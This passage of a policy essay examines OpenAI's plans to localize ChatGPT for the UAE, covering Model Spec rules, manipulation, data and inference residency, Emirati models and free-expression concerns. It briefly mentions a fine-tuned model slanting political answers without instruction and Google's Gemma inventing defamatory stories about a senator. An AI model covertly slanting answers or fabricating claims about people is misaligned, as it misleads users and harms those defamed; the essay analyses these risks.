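The government version has more protection than the February post suggests. In that post, OpenAI lists legal notices among its promises for consumer products, but the Model Spec requires them wherever local law changes the answers of a "local deployment", which would ordinarily include a chatbot built for the UAE's government. G42 could not switch the notices off as a developer, because the rule ranks above developers' instructions.

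OpenAI itself could waive the notices for the government version without breaking the order of authority, because a system message can override a system-level rule. Doing the same in consumer ChatGPT would break OpenAI's separate promise of transparency. The rule also covers only what the law requires, so it would not require a notice if a ministry merely preferred not to mention a failed programme.

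Users would still have some protection, because under the rule on confidential instructions the model should not quietly follow an instruction in a way that misleads them. In OpenAI's example, a developer allows only metric units and a user asks for a distance in miles. The model should explain that it cannot answer in miles, then give the distance in kilometres. By the same logic, a government chatbot told to avoid a subject should admit that it cannot discuss it. But OpenAI makes an exception for instructions explicitly marked as confidential, and a government could mark its instructions that way.

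The rules would produce roughly these results:

| Change | Consumer ChatGPT in the UAE | Government version |
|---|---|---|
| Using Emirati Arabic and a local tone | Allowed | Allowed |
| Leaving out content that the law prohibits | Allowed, with a notice | Allowed, with a notice unless OpenAI waives it |
| Leaving out lawful criticism because the government dislikes it | Not allowed | Allowed on a developer's explicit instruction, unless it amounts to manipulation |
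| Taking the government's side | Only when the user asks for that viewpoint | Allowed on a developer's explicit instruction, unless it amounts to manipulation |
| Tailoring political messages to manipulate a particular group | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Helping with persecution or mass surveillance | Not allowed | Not allowed |

Fine-tuning complicates the rows about lawful criticism and taking sides. Authority levels rank written instructions, but a fine-tuned model could favour the government without being instructed to. That would conflict with OpenAI's insistence that only an explicit instruction may override objectivity. It would also fit poorly with the root-level rule that the model may pursue only goals that follow from its instructions and the Model Spec.

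OpenAI could easily repair this conflict by adding an instruction to answer from the government's point of view. The slant would then come from an authorized source, although the user might still see neither the instruction nor the training examples. OpenAI's promise about localization for consumer ChatGPT covers any method, including fine-tuning. Its March statement mentions only system messages.

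### Would an official political line count as manipulation?

OpenAI's rules on objectivity would probably not prevent it from building a chatbot with the political line that Semafor's unnamed source described, because a developer can override them. Its restrictions on manipulation, which apply to every product, would be harder to satisfy.

OpenAI restricts manipulation in two places, with different wording. The root rule covers only content designed to manipulate the political views of specific people or demographic groups. OpenAI allows the model to write a persuasive speech for an election candidate if the audience is general, but not posts that use economic worries to turn British 18-to-25-year-olds against their government. The red-line principle is broader. It covers "scaled" as well as targeted manipulation, and also the undermining of human autonomy. The principle does not define manipulation.

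There is a good case that an official line would break neither rule. A ministry's chatbot that gave the ministry's view would resemble its website or spokesperson, and people would know whose chatbot they were using. OpenAI explicitly lets developers choose a viewpoint, as in the affirmative action example, so taking a side cannot be enough to count as manipulation. It also lets its models write political arguments for a general audience. The Model Spec tells the model not to steer users towards an agenda "of its own", but this agenda would belong to the government.

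The opposing argument begins with the fact that many people use chatbots to find out what is true and may not suspect a slant. OpenAI's rule against agendas lists concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis and leaving out viewpoints as ways of steering a user. OpenAI also calls forming opinions a core part of human autonomy, which the red-line principle protects. A state service that steered people this way over thousands of conversations would be doing so at scale.

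Even the narrow root rule might apply. One of OpenAI's examples of a prohibited request is to persuade "Indian voters", an entire national electorate, to turn against their government. If Indian voters count as a demographic group, Emirati citizens probably do too, and it should make no difference that the content favours the government. An Emirati service could still argue that it was addressing everyone in the country in the same way, without exploiting anything particular to them.

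Which of these readings applies should depend on the audience and on how openly the slant is disclosed. A civil servant who asks for a speech defending a policy wants the government's position, so providing it manipulates nobody. A public service that presents the same position as neutral information, while leaving out evidence that a programme failed, comes much closer to what OpenAI prohibits. A clear label would help users discount the slant, but it would not give them the omitted evidence.

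OpenAI could also object under its usage policies, a separate set of rules for customers, which prohibit political campaigning and lobbying, including producing political messages at scale. Whether a government's everyday defence of itself counts as campaigning is also open to interpretation. OpenAI would be interpreting its own rules, and it wants to keep the customer.

### Later versions, and how closely models follow them

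OpenAI has revised the Model Spec at least three times since October 2025. It describes the December 2025 update as mainly about teenagers. The August 2026 update covered teenagers again, along with false premises in users' questions and the limits of what models can do. OpenAI mentions neither localization nor the red-line principles in its summaries of these two updates. A copy on CSDN, a Chinese site for programmers, appears to be the December version, and its red-line principles, legal exception and definitions of the authority levels match the October text. The exception was therefore probably in force when OpenAI published its February post, which does not repeat the exception.

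OpenAI announced its most recent revision, a larger one, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. It reorganized the document around five values, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI also revised the order of authority, adjusted some defaults, and added others on supporting human agency and following relevant social norms.

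Those new defaults could affect localization in opposite ways. A default of following social norms could justify more local variation, because norms differ between countries. A default of supporting people's ability to understand and choose for themselves would count against hiding information from them. The adjustment of defaults also matters because objectivity was a default in the October 2025 text.

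The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new versions and found many small edits, but judged the two "philosophically and practically similar". This makes a major reversal on localization unlikely, but the legal exception is only a few words long and could have been changed in a small edit.

Written rules are also an imperfect guide to what a model will do. OpenAI describes the Model Spec as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of its current models. OpenAI measured the difference by testing models on scenarios drawn from the whole document. GPT-4o, an older model, complied 72% of the time, GPT-5 Thinking 89% and the later GPT-5.4 Thinking 87%. These scores cover everything from safety to tone, so they do not measure how often a model gives a slanted political answer.

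A standard model's score might not apply to the UAE's government version. OpenAI warns that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, and fine-tuning could do the same. OpenAI would have to test the tuned model separately, in Arabic and on Emirati subjects, to know whether it still followed the rules.

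## The governments' position: AI that a state can host and shape

OpenAI's rules determine how far a customer may adapt its models. Governments that want their own version are also concerned about how much of the state's work should depend on a foreign company. Emirati officials discuss this in terms of sovereign AI. In *Homegrown talent, sovereign AI and trust to power UAE's AI-native government*, Alzaabi (2026) interviewed Faisal Al Hawi, who directs the AI Factory at Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement. He defines sovereign AI as a country's ability to build, manage and govern its own AI systems with local infrastructure, data, talent and regulations. A tuned ChatGPT would meet only part of that definition, because an American company builds it.

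### The case for a national version

Unlike a company, a government has to serve everyone entitled to a service, in a language they understand. According to AB magazine's *Rise of the sovereign AI ecosystem*, the world's 400 million Arabic speakers can run into language and cultural problems with ChatGPT and its Chinese rival DeepSeek. The strongest models now understand dialect well, and their remaining errors are often in tone and framing. Those errors still matter in a public service because they can confuse or offend the person who asked.

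Answers also have to fit local law and institutions. A resident renewing a trade licence needs to know which authority issues it and what the fee is. A general model might give advice that applies in another country, and the resident might not notice.

Confidentiality is an even stronger argument. Officials who use a chatbot may paste in medical records, tenders or draft laws, and a foreign court or intelligence service may be able to obtain that text once it leaves the country. For this reason, Al Hawi wants sensitive public data to stay under national control.

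A foreign supplier can also raise its prices, retire a model that a ministry relies on, or change the rules its models follow. Al Hawi warns that relying solely on external technology creates dependencies in data, infrastructure and decision-making. The UAE's AI minister, Omar Al Olama, has warned more broadly against the concentration of technological power, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UAE AI Minister Pushes for Guardrails to Keep AI From Becoming 'Tyrannical'*.

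Democratic governments make similar demands. The United States has no foreign supplier to worry about, yet OpenAI built a separate product, ChatGPT Gov, for its agencies. According to Nover's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Gov*, the company said the product's security features could handle "non-public, sensitive information". In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requiring agencies to buy only language models that met its standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. Neutrality is a very different aim from promoting a royal political line, but the American government also claimed the right to decide which answers are acceptable from the models it buys.

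These arguments don't all support the same product. Any state might want to keep its files in the country and answer people in their own language. But Al Hawi also says that sovereign AI lets the UAE shape technology to fit its "national priorities, cultural values, and future vision". This could cover both a chatbot that knows Emirati wedding customs and one that defends the ruling family. Only the first is clearly a better service for the public. An elected government that slanted its chatbot would at least risk losing votes, whereas residents of the UAE cannot vote their rulers out.

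### Four kinds of control

A state may control where its data sits, where the model runs, who holds the weights and what the model says. It can have one of these without the others. In early December 2026, the UAE's position was roughly as follows:

| Kind of control | What the UAE has | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Where data sits | Local storage for eligible organizations since November 2025 | Local storage of logins, billing details and data sent to outside services |
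| Where the model runs | Local inference for eligible organizations since August 2026, including the food-import pilot; ADNOC's agents will also run locally | A say in which models OpenAI offers there; a guarantee that all other processing stays local |
| Who holds the weights | Its own models, and any open-weight model it downloads | The weights of the models behind ChatGPT |
| Who decides what the model says | The instructions and documents in its own services | Control of OpenAI's training and rules; the terms of the reported fine-tuning are unknown |

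The first step was local data storage. On 25 November 2025, OpenAI announced that businesses, universities and developers could keep their data in the UAE free of charge (Cabral, *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*). The service, known as data residency, covers conversations, uploaded files and backups, but is not available to users of consumer ChatGPT. UAE law does not explicitly require companies to keep their data in the country, so local storage is optional for many customers.

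Files kept in Abu Dhabi can still be subject to American law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can order an American company to hand over data it controls, even when the data is stored abroad. G42 offers other countries a "digital embassies" scheme that also separates location from law. A country runs its AI on machines abroad, and an agreement between governments keeps its data and systems under its own law. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, said the aim was "full sovereign control" for every government, according to The National (2026).

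The UAE tells other countries that the location of their data and computing matters little, while seeking local storage and computing for itself. These positions are compatible if the legal agreement is strong enough. But a digital embassy would rest on an agreement between states, whereas OpenAI's data residency is a feature of a commercial service, which the company can change more easily.

Inference residency, which keeps the model's computing in the country, followed in August 2026. The UAE joined the United States and Europe, the only other places where OpenAI offers it, according to Middle East AI News' *OpenAI now offers inference residency to UAE enterprise users*. Farouk El Hamzawi, OpenAI's regional head of enterprise, told Fast Company Middle East that this creates "a closed regional loop for both data storage and processing".

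OpenAI warns on its help page that text from an uploaded PDF or Word file may still be extracted abroad. That would matter to a ministry uploading confidential documents, because the extracted text contains the confidential information. Web searches and connected apps also send information to other companies, which handle it under their own terms.

OpenAI decides which models run in the UAE and when. By October, it had replaced GPT-5.2, the launch model, with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. By late November, it offered the GPT-5.6 family there but was already selling newer models elsewhere. Customers who choose local inference also lose some features, including workspace agents. This is awkward for the UAE, which plans to run much of its government with agents, although it can get them in other ways.

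In ADNOC's deal for OpenAI Frontier, for example, the Emirati company G42 will supply the computing, Stanciuc reports. G42 will therefore help run the hardware, but that does not give it access to the model.

### Who holds the weights

To run a model in Abu Dhabi, OpenAI has to put the model's weights on machines there. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without OpenAI, retrain it and strip out its safeguards. The company therefore tries to protect the weights from its partners as well as from outsiders.

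In its security paper for OpenAI for Countries, OpenAI promises that no person or organization will gain access to its models without its direct approval. It also promises to continuously oversee everyone who has access and to protect against physical intrusion, insiders and supply-chain tampering. It calls part of that protection "hardware-backed" but does not explain the term. In the usual design, the weights stay encrypted until they reach a chip whose cryptographic signature shows that it is running approved software. The owner of the building could switch such a machine off but could not read the weights inside it.

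The security paper also gives OpenAI grounds to withhold a model. OpenAI plans to assess the risks of each new deployment and warns that some advanced models may be unsuitable for certain sites. It is working with the American bodies that oversee export controls. One of the paper's three guiding principles is to keep the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in the United States, so a partner country should not expect its data centre to take priority.

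The same rules would presumably apply to the government version that OpenAI was designing with G42. OpenAI has typically let developers fine-tune its models by uploading examples, then trained and hosted the result itself. If it did the same here, G42 would never receive the tuned weights. Even a separate LoRA adapter would be useless without the base model it was trained to modify. But the UAE could keep the training examples and use them to tune another company's model.

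Some of OpenAI's models do not have this restriction. Since June 2026, customers have been able to run its open-weight gpt-oss models on dedicated machines in Abu Dhabi, according to Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026). A ministry could also move these models to its own computers and tune them without asking OpenAI. It would gain control but have to use less capable models, because OpenAI does not publish the weights of its strongest ones.

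### Who decides what the model says

The UAE has the most control over answers that come from its own documents, as in the food-import pilot. It has less control over answers to general questions about Emirati history, which depend mainly on what the model learned in training.

The government has tried to influence those answers too. In November 2025, Al Olama launched AI in the Ring, a test that puts 250 prompts about the country's history, culture and social norms to ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini and other systems (Al Qaydi, 2025, *UAE launches 'AI in the ring'*). The government promised to share the results so that developers could see how their models interpret the country's values. Al Olama reasoned that everyone will eventually ask such systems about the UAE, so the country needs to know how they portray it.

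Such a test could improve accuracy by catching errors that any developer would want to fix, such as confusing two Emirati festivals. But a score for alignment with local values could also penalize an accurate answer that the government dislikes, so the test's value depends on who writes the reference answers. The test also gives governments influence rather than control, because developers can ignore the results.

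A government can get much of what it wants from its own version without controlling what the model says. Storing data and running the model locally address most confidentiality concerns, although gaps remain, and retrieval can supply local rules and fees. A government that wants fine-tuning only for dialect and official style could publish its training examples without embarrassment.

### Why the UAE does not rely on its own models

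The day after the Semafor story, Issandr Amrani reposted Albergotti's opening paragraphs in an online diary and asked why the UAE was not relying on its own models, "even if they are not as advanced". The state can hold the weights of those models and choose their training data, which OpenAI does not allow with ChatGPT.

The UAE has several models it can host and shape. *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic* (2026) describes three Arabic models that Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute released in January 2026. They led the Open Arabic LLM Leaderboard across model sizes, according to *UAE's Falcon-H1 Arabic tops Open Arabic LLM rankings* (Mitchell, 2026). That is an achievement, although such leaderboards reveal little about how well a model handles dialect, which is the speciality of Jais 3.

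Two other models are built for reasoning. Falcon H1R, also from the Technology Innovation Institute, scored 88.1% on the 2024 edition of AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school pupils. It beat larger models from Microsoft, Alibaba and Nvidia, according to Middle East AI News' *Abu Dhabi's TII releases compact reasoning model Falcon-H1R*. It is cheap for a ministry to run because it has only seven billion weights. But frontier models were already ahead. In December 2025, OpenAI had reported a perfect score for GPT-5.2 on the 2025 edition, a similar test with different questions.

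K2 Think V2, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI), is ten times larger than Falcon H1R. MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026) calls the model "fully sovereign". Outsiders can inspect and reproduce every stage of its development, according to the press release in AAP's *MBZUAI Launches K2 Think V2*. OpenAI offers nothing comparable for ChatGPT. A government could check K2's training data and keep using the model whatever happened to the developer.

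The performance claims for K2 are more modest. The press release reports leading results in mathematics, science and following instructions, but only among open-source reasoning systems. AcademicJobs' *MBZUAI K2 Think V2* compares it with OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, both from 2024. Developers usually choose comparisons that favor their models, so the absence of the newest American systems suggests K2 trails them.

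AcademicJobs also cites a test by the firm Artificial Analysis that measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. K2 Think V2 did so 52% of the time, down from 89% for the model it was built on. The test measures caution more than knowledge, and some leading models have similar rates. Even so, a government would need to add safeguards before letting K2 answer the public on its own.

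These results explain some of the UAE's choices. A local model may be good enough to draft a routine letter in Arabic, but ADNOC wants AI to produce a complete development plan for an oil or gas field in hours, which now takes months. Slightly better reasoning could be worth a great deal there. OpenAI also supplies engineers and a finished platform for agents, which do not come with downloaded weights.

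Al Olama expects the market to consolidate around "a few predominant models in the world" (Cabral, 2026, *Stargate UAE data centre to cost more than $30bn, AI minister says*). If he is right, the UAE has good reason to work with the owner of one of those models while keeping its own as a fallback. A national model also doesn't change the answers ChatGPT gives its existing users, so if the government cares about those answers, it needs a relationship with OpenAI.

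### Dependence on OpenAI and Washington

A state that rents a tuned model still depends on its supplier. OpenAI could stop offering the model, delay the next one or decide that a site in Abu Dhabi was unsuitable. The tuning would also become outdated with each new base model. After a few years, officials might have organized their work around a service that nobody else could provide, which would leave the UAE with less bargaining power than when it signed.

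The UAE also depends on American policy. In July 2026, the United States moved the UAE into a more trusted category for export controls, which makes advanced technology easier to obtain, according to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*. Washington could withdraw that status. G42 is also piloting a system that shows American officials in real time who is using American chips in the UAE. The embassy presents this as a way to earn trust, and an American official it quotes calls it voluntary. But the system still lets a foreign government see who is using the computers on which the UAE hopes to run its sovereign AI.

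Even with its own models, the UAE still depends on the United States, because training their successors requires advanced chips, and the best ones are American. But having its own models softens the effect of a dispute. If new deliveries stopped, chips already in Abu Dhabi could keep running K2 or Falcon, whereas OpenAI could end access to ChatGPT the same day.

Emirati leaders have accepted these risks openly. "We are not hedging. We are not diversifying away," the ambassador to Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, says of American technology. That is hard to reconcile with Al Hawi's wish to reduce reliance on foreign suppliers. In practice, the UAE is diversifying among American companies. Abu Dhabi has deployed Microsoft's Copilot to 35,000 civil servants, for example, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. This protects the UAE against a dispute with one company,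 but not against a change in US policy.

Governments can reply that full independence was never available. According to The National (2026), G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, argued at a summit in Dubai that many countries lack even the electricity to run a frontier model at scale. The World Economic Forum's *AI Infrastructure in the Age of Sovereignty* (2026) treats sovereignty as a spectrum that runs from trusted foreign partnerships to extensive domestic ownership. If a ministry refused any arrangement with OpenAI, its staff might use consumer ChatGPT anyway, sending confidential text abroad without anyone keeping a record. Local storage and inference are a clear improvement on that, even if OpenAI keeps the weights.

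The reply is persuasive for data but weaker for a tuned model. Machine-readable regulations remain useful after a contract ends, as do stored files if the customer can export them, but a tuned model that exists only on OpenAI's terms does not. A government would best protect itself by keeping its own copies of the training examples and tests, and by regularly checking whether a model it holds could take over the essential work.

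## The critics' positions: it spreads censorship, or it will not hold

Governments have good reasons for wanting their own ChatGPT, but free-expression advocates worry about how a government like the UAE's would use one and which governments would ask for one next. Albergotti, who broke the story, instead expects states to find AI harder to control than social media. Most of the advocates were writing about chatbots in general, so their arguments need testing against the two Emirati products.

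### The UAE's record on speech

Freedom House, an American organization that scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, gives the UAE 18 points out of 100 in *United Arab Emirates* (2026). Seven hereditary rulers hold ultimate executive, legislative and judicial authority, and the country bans political parties. Freedom House gives it no points for independent media or independent courts.

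The UAE scores slightly better on internet freedom, with 28 out of 100. Freedom House's *United Arab Emirates*, a chapter of the 2025 report Freedom on the Net, gives it 14 of 25 points for access, 9 of 35 for limits on content and 5 of 40 for users' rights. People can get online fairly easily, but the authorities block some websites and arrest people for what they write.

Human Rights Watch describes a "zero-tolerance policy toward government criticism" in *World Report 2026; United Arab Emirates* (2026). It says the authorities have used the broadly worded Penal Code and Cybercrime Law to imprison citizens and residents over social media posts. In March 2025, a court upheld the convictions of 53 human rights defenders and dissidents, including the blogger Ahmed Mansoor, who is serving 15 years. Human Rights Watch has a personal connection to the case because Mansoor sits on one of its advisory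 committees. But the American government, a close ally of the UAE, also reported "serious restrictions on freedom of expression", including censorship, in its *2024 Country Reports on Human Rights Practices*.

Conditions appear to have worsened since the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026) cites an Amnesty International count of more than 1,000 arrests across all six Gulf monarchies in a crackdown on information about the war. In the UAE, the authorities have arbitrarily detained at least five Shia Muslim foreign residents since the attack, according to Human Rights Watch's *UAE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *United Arab Emirates* (2026) describes the case of Samuel Peter Oyay, a South Sudanese political commentator who had spent a year in prison there without charge.

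Reporters Without Borders raised the UAE from 164th to 158th of 180 countries in its 2026 press freedom index, but still classes the situation as "very serious", according to State Media Monitor (2026).

Emirati authorities present many of these cases as matters of security. They accused Mansoor and four others of using online writing to support a terrorist organization. In January 2025, they designated 11 dissidents and relatives as terrorists, citing alleged ties to the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. But Human Rights Watch says the charges in the mass trial arose from peaceful activism, particularly the founding of an advocacy group in 2010.

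The government has also shown some leniency. In 2024, a court gave 57 Bangladeshis long sentences over protests in Abu Dhabi against Bangladesh's government. The UAE's president pardoned all of them within about two months, although the authorities then began to deport them and the law did not change.

These laws mainly punish people for what they publish, and how they apply to a chatbot answering one person in private is less clear. For example, Human Rights Watch says the Penal Code criminalizes campaigns for the rights of lesbian, gay, bisexual and transgender people. Albergotti's hypothetical message about gay rights is therefore closer to existing Emirati law than the article suggests. But explaining gay rights to someone who asks is not obviously a campaign. ChatGPT might answer most such questions or almost none, depending on how broadly OpenAI read the law.

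### How one concession could lead to others

Localization makes it easier for a company to accept a government's restrictions. A company with a single global product has a strong reason to refuse a restriction, because accepting it would change the product for everyone. Once the company can adjust its answers by country, it can satisfy one government without affecting users elsewhere. The next government can then ask for the same treatment, and a refusal looks like a judgement on that government rather than a general policy.

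Many other governments might ask for a similar version of ChatGPT. *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure* (Hendrix and Jahangir, 2026) reports that only 9.1% of the world's internet users live in countries that Freedom House considers free online. The other 90.9% include people in partly free countries, so most of them live under less severe restrictions than the UAE's. But *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Freedom House, 2026) records a sixteenth consecutive year of decline in internet freedom, and says officials in some countries abused new laws on AI-generated content to curtail speech.

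Jordi Calvet-Bademunt (2026), in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics*, warns that governments increasingly influence chatbots and that many companies apply the same policies worldwide. The second point partly supports OpenAI's approach, because if a company is going to obey a restrictive law, users elsewhere are better off when it obeys only in that country.

Nicolas Suzor worries about restrictions spreading beyond their country of origin in *An Export We Don't Want*. Suzor sits on the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, and wrote the essay after the Board found that leading models were more reluctant to criticize repressive governments. Suzor calls the possible result "censorship-by-proxy", but does not claim to know the cause and says inadequate checks could explain much of it.

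Companies sometimes give in to officials when no law requires it. Jacob Mchangama describes a hearing at which US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's Gemma model had invented defamatory stories about her and a conservative activist. When told that such models sometimes make things up, Blackburn said Google should "shut it down", and the next day the company disabled consumer access to Gemma. Google had a good reason to act, since the stories were false, but the case suggests that a company may respond to an official's anger long before a court orders it to.

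Facebook, Google and Apple have long removed content to satisfy local law, so OpenAI would set little new precedent by doing the same with consumer ChatGPT in the UAE. A government version with an official political line would be a more important precedent. Albergotti expects the Emirati product to be among the first local versions of ChatGPT, and later customers could reasonably ask for whatever the UAE received. OpenAI's red-line principles might give it grounds to refuse, but they don't settle when an official line becomes manipulation.

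### A slanted answer compared with a blocked page

Slant is harder to notice in a chatbot than censorship is on a blocked page or bias is in a state newspaper. Someone who meets a blocked page knows that something is missing, and a newspaper's readers can see who publishes it and allow for that. A chatbot gives fewer clues because it writes about a disputed policy in the same even tone it uses for a recipe. It can also answer follow-up questions with the same slant, so a user who asks whether the first answer was fair may be told that it was.

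Advocates expect this to matter more as people rely on AI for more of what they read. Mchangama points out that companies are building AI into search engines, email and word processors. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights warns in *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (2025) that language models influence people's access to information and their understanding of current events. It cites Humain, a Saudi company building a model similar to ChatGPT's, and calls for human rights checks with clear safeguards. In its summary of the Semafor story, The Decoder adds that even small changes to cultural narratives can have lasting effects, but gives no evidence.

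The UAE already tries to influence opinion through people who may look independent. In April 2025, Dubai's tourism authority launched a programme to pay social media influencers to promote pro-government narratives, according to Freedom House. Rights groups called it propaganda, although a tourism authority also has ordinary reasons to pay for flattering videos. Freedom House also says that the authorities and their supporters use sophisticated technology to spread disinformation. These reports make it more plausible that someone in the government wanted a chatbot with a political line, as Semafor's unnamed source said, but not that OpenAI agreed to supply one.

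Whether a slanted chatbot is worse than a blocked page depends on what people use it for. A resident who asks a ministry's chatbot how much a visa costs gets a useful answer that a blocked page would not provide. On political questions, a slanted answer could do more harm than a blocked page because it may satisfy the user's curiosity with a partial account. People accustomed to state media might discount what a government chatbot tells them, but if it has been accurate about fees and forms, they might also come to trust it on politics.

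This criticism applies mainly to the government version. In consumer ChatGPT, OpenAI plans to tell users when it removes something for legal reasons, so the restriction should be closer to a visible omission than to a statement of the government's views.

### What the UN principles ask of a company

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) offer a standard for companies whose legal duties conflict with people's rights. They are not a treaty, so a user could not sue OpenAI for breaching them. Under Principle 23, which Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* reproduces, a company should obey applicable law and respect internationally recognized human rights wherever it operates. When the two conflict, it should "seek ways to honour the principles" of those rights. It should also treat any risk of contributing to gross abuses as seriously as a risk of breaking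 the law.

Under the principle, a company has to look for the option that does the least damage. It doesn't have to ignore local law, but "the law requires it" is not a complete answer. The British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL) lists several options: complying in a different way, challenging the law in court, delaying compliance, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country.

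Not all of these would work in the UAE. A court challenge is unlikely to succeed in a country where Freedom House rates judicial independence zero out of four. Open defiance could expose local staff to prosecution. OpenAI could more realistically change how it complies, by asking officials to put each demand in writing and cite the law behind it, interpreting that law narrowly, and publishing a list of the subjects affected.

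International law also helps separate acceptable restrictions from unacceptable ones, but OpenAI's exception for legal compliance does not. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a state may limit expression only by law and only when necessary for purposes such as protecting other people's reputations, national security or public order. A ban on publishing bank details could pass that test, but a ban on all criticism of a ruler could not, because shielding a government from criticism is not one of the permitted purposes.

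Principle 23 offers even less support for an official political line. It covers companies facing a conflict between a law and people's rights. If a government only wants a chatbot to be kinder about its policies, it is making a request as a customer, and OpenAI can decline without breaking any law.

### Does the case for staying cover both products?

OpenAI argues that if it didn't obey Emirati content law, residents would risk losing ChatGPT altogether, including its help with homework, medical questions and programming. Leaving might also achieve little politically, since the UAE has other chatbots and could keep its present laws.

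Many people in the UAE already depend on OpenAI's products. According to OpenAI, the institutions that use ChatGPT include Khalifa University, NYU Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates University and the Higher Colleges of Technology (The National, 2025). A complete withdrawal would affect these organizational customers as well as members of the public.

This is a good reason to keep an adapted consumer ChatGPT, provided that a real law requires each removal, the removals are narrow enough that ChatGPT remains useful on public affairs as well as homework, and users can see that something is missing. If Emirati officials interpreted their laws broadly, the second condition could fail, and ChatGPT would still be an excellent programming tool but a poor way to learn how the country is governed.

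The argument also assumes that OpenAI has to choose between obeying and leaving. Albergotti does not report that the UAE threatened to block ChatGPT. The country wants OpenAI's models for its oil company, its investment fund and its civil service, and the Stargate data centre ties the two sides together. OpenAI could use this to negotiate narrower restrictions. But the UAE has influence too, since Emirati money helps to finance OpenAI. MEA Tech Watch's *OpenAI’s “Stargate UAE” Sparks Debate Over AI, Democracy, and Authoritarianism* (2025) quotes an unnamed political adviser who predicted that "any restriction to free speech that applies today would also apply to OpenAI". This is only a guess, but it is consistent with OpenAI's plan to follow Emirati law.

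The case for staying is much weaker for the government version. If OpenAI declined to build it, the public would still have consumer ChatGPT, and ministries could use the standard models. The dialect and official style are easy to justify as improvements to a service, but a political line is harder to justify because residents would lose nothing useful if OpenAI refused to provide one.

The UAE could change this calculation by making the political line a condition of keeping ChatGPT available. There is no public evidence that it has. If it did, OpenAI would have to weigh the public's access to one chatbot against the effects of slanting another, and agreeing would reward a threat that any other government could copy.

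OpenAI's wider argument about national choice is also awkward in the UAE. At a panel on infrastructure in May 2025, where he also spoke of localizing models, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon said of partner countries, "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering" (Schwartz, 2025, *OpenAI wants to help countries develop their own AI capabilities*). In the UAE, the steering would be done by rulers whom residents cannot vote out.

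Defenders could reply that a refusal would only send the UAE to another supplier, perhaps a Chinese one. OpenAI presents its Emirati partnership as a way to pre-empt China's influence, according to MEA Tech Watch. The site also reports that Valentin Weber of the German Council on Foreign Relations thinks the deal forces the UAE to choose between American and Chinese technology, but that Chinese AI already used for Emirati surveillance will remain for years.

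OpenAI probably could not prevent a government from offering a slanted chatbot, because other suppliers are available. Kiril Evtimov, G42's chief technology officer, said on the same panel as Kwon that countries could use open-source models to put AI into government services. But these alternatives also weaken the case for OpenAI's involvement. If a ministry can tune an open model to defend its policies, residents gain nothing from having OpenAI do it, and OpenAI's version would carry the authority of the ChatGPT name.

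### Why Albergotti expects control to fail

Albergotti argues that governments will have much more trouble controlling AI models than they had censoring and manipulating social media. One reason is that a moderator can delete a particular post, but a chatbot writes a new answer each time, and its developer cannot check every possible answer in advance.

Some forbidden answers will get through, but a government may not need perfect control. If 100,000 people each asked a chatbot one prohibited question and its restrictions worked 99% of the time, about 1,000 would get a forbidden answer and 99,000 would not. If the aim is to influence what most people believe, that could count as a success.

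Content that escapes the censors also spreads less easily from a chatbot than on social media. A social media post can reach millions of people before anyone removes it, whereas a chatbot's answer reaches one person, who has to publish it before others can read it. In the UAE, publishing it could violate the Cybercrime Law.

Chatbots also give governments fewer targets. To control social media, a state has to deal with a vast number of people who post, whereas a popular chatbot has one developer, which can change the answers for a whole country by editing a system message. Lawfare, an American site on law and security, describes how China combines rules for AI with vague concepts such as "social order" to produce "censorship by design". Chinese developers have to build the state's limits into their products. The UAE has less power over an American company than China has over its own, but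 OpenAI has already said that it will follow Emirati law in consumer ChatGPT.

Users may also censor themselves. Freedom House gives the UAE the worst possible scores for online self-censorship (zero out of four) and surveillance (zero out of six). Someone who believes the authorities can read a conversation may never ask the question that would expose a gap in the chatbot's restrictions.

Albergotti thinks the immediate danger to a company that censors is bad press. That gives free-expression advocates some influence, particularly over consumer ChatGPT, which journalists in the UAE can test. Albergotti adds that AI companies make fewer grand statements about free speech and democracy than social media companies once did. OpenAI is a partial exception, since it talks of spreading "democratic AI".

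### Open-weight models as an escape

Albergotti's other reason, which is harder to dismiss, is that an open-weight model can run on a person's own device, where no company can see the questions or alter the answers. A government that can tell OpenAI to change ChatGPT cannot remotely edit a file on someone's phone. When Google disabled consumer access to Gemma, people who had already downloaded the model could still use their copies.

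A model's size determines which devices can run it. Developers often compress each weight to four bits, or half a byte, with some loss of accuracy. A model with 7 billion weights then needs about 3.5 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good phone. One with 70 billion weights needs about 35 gigabytes and a powerful computer. People who want an unrestricted model on a phone therefore have to accept one much weaker than ChatGPT.

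That weakness matters especially in the UAE. The open-weight models that Altakrori and colleagues tested answered only about half of the questions correctly in Emirati Arabic. A small model may also have little information about local politics and none about events after its training ended. It could search the web for recent news, but it would run into the same blocked sites as any other search.

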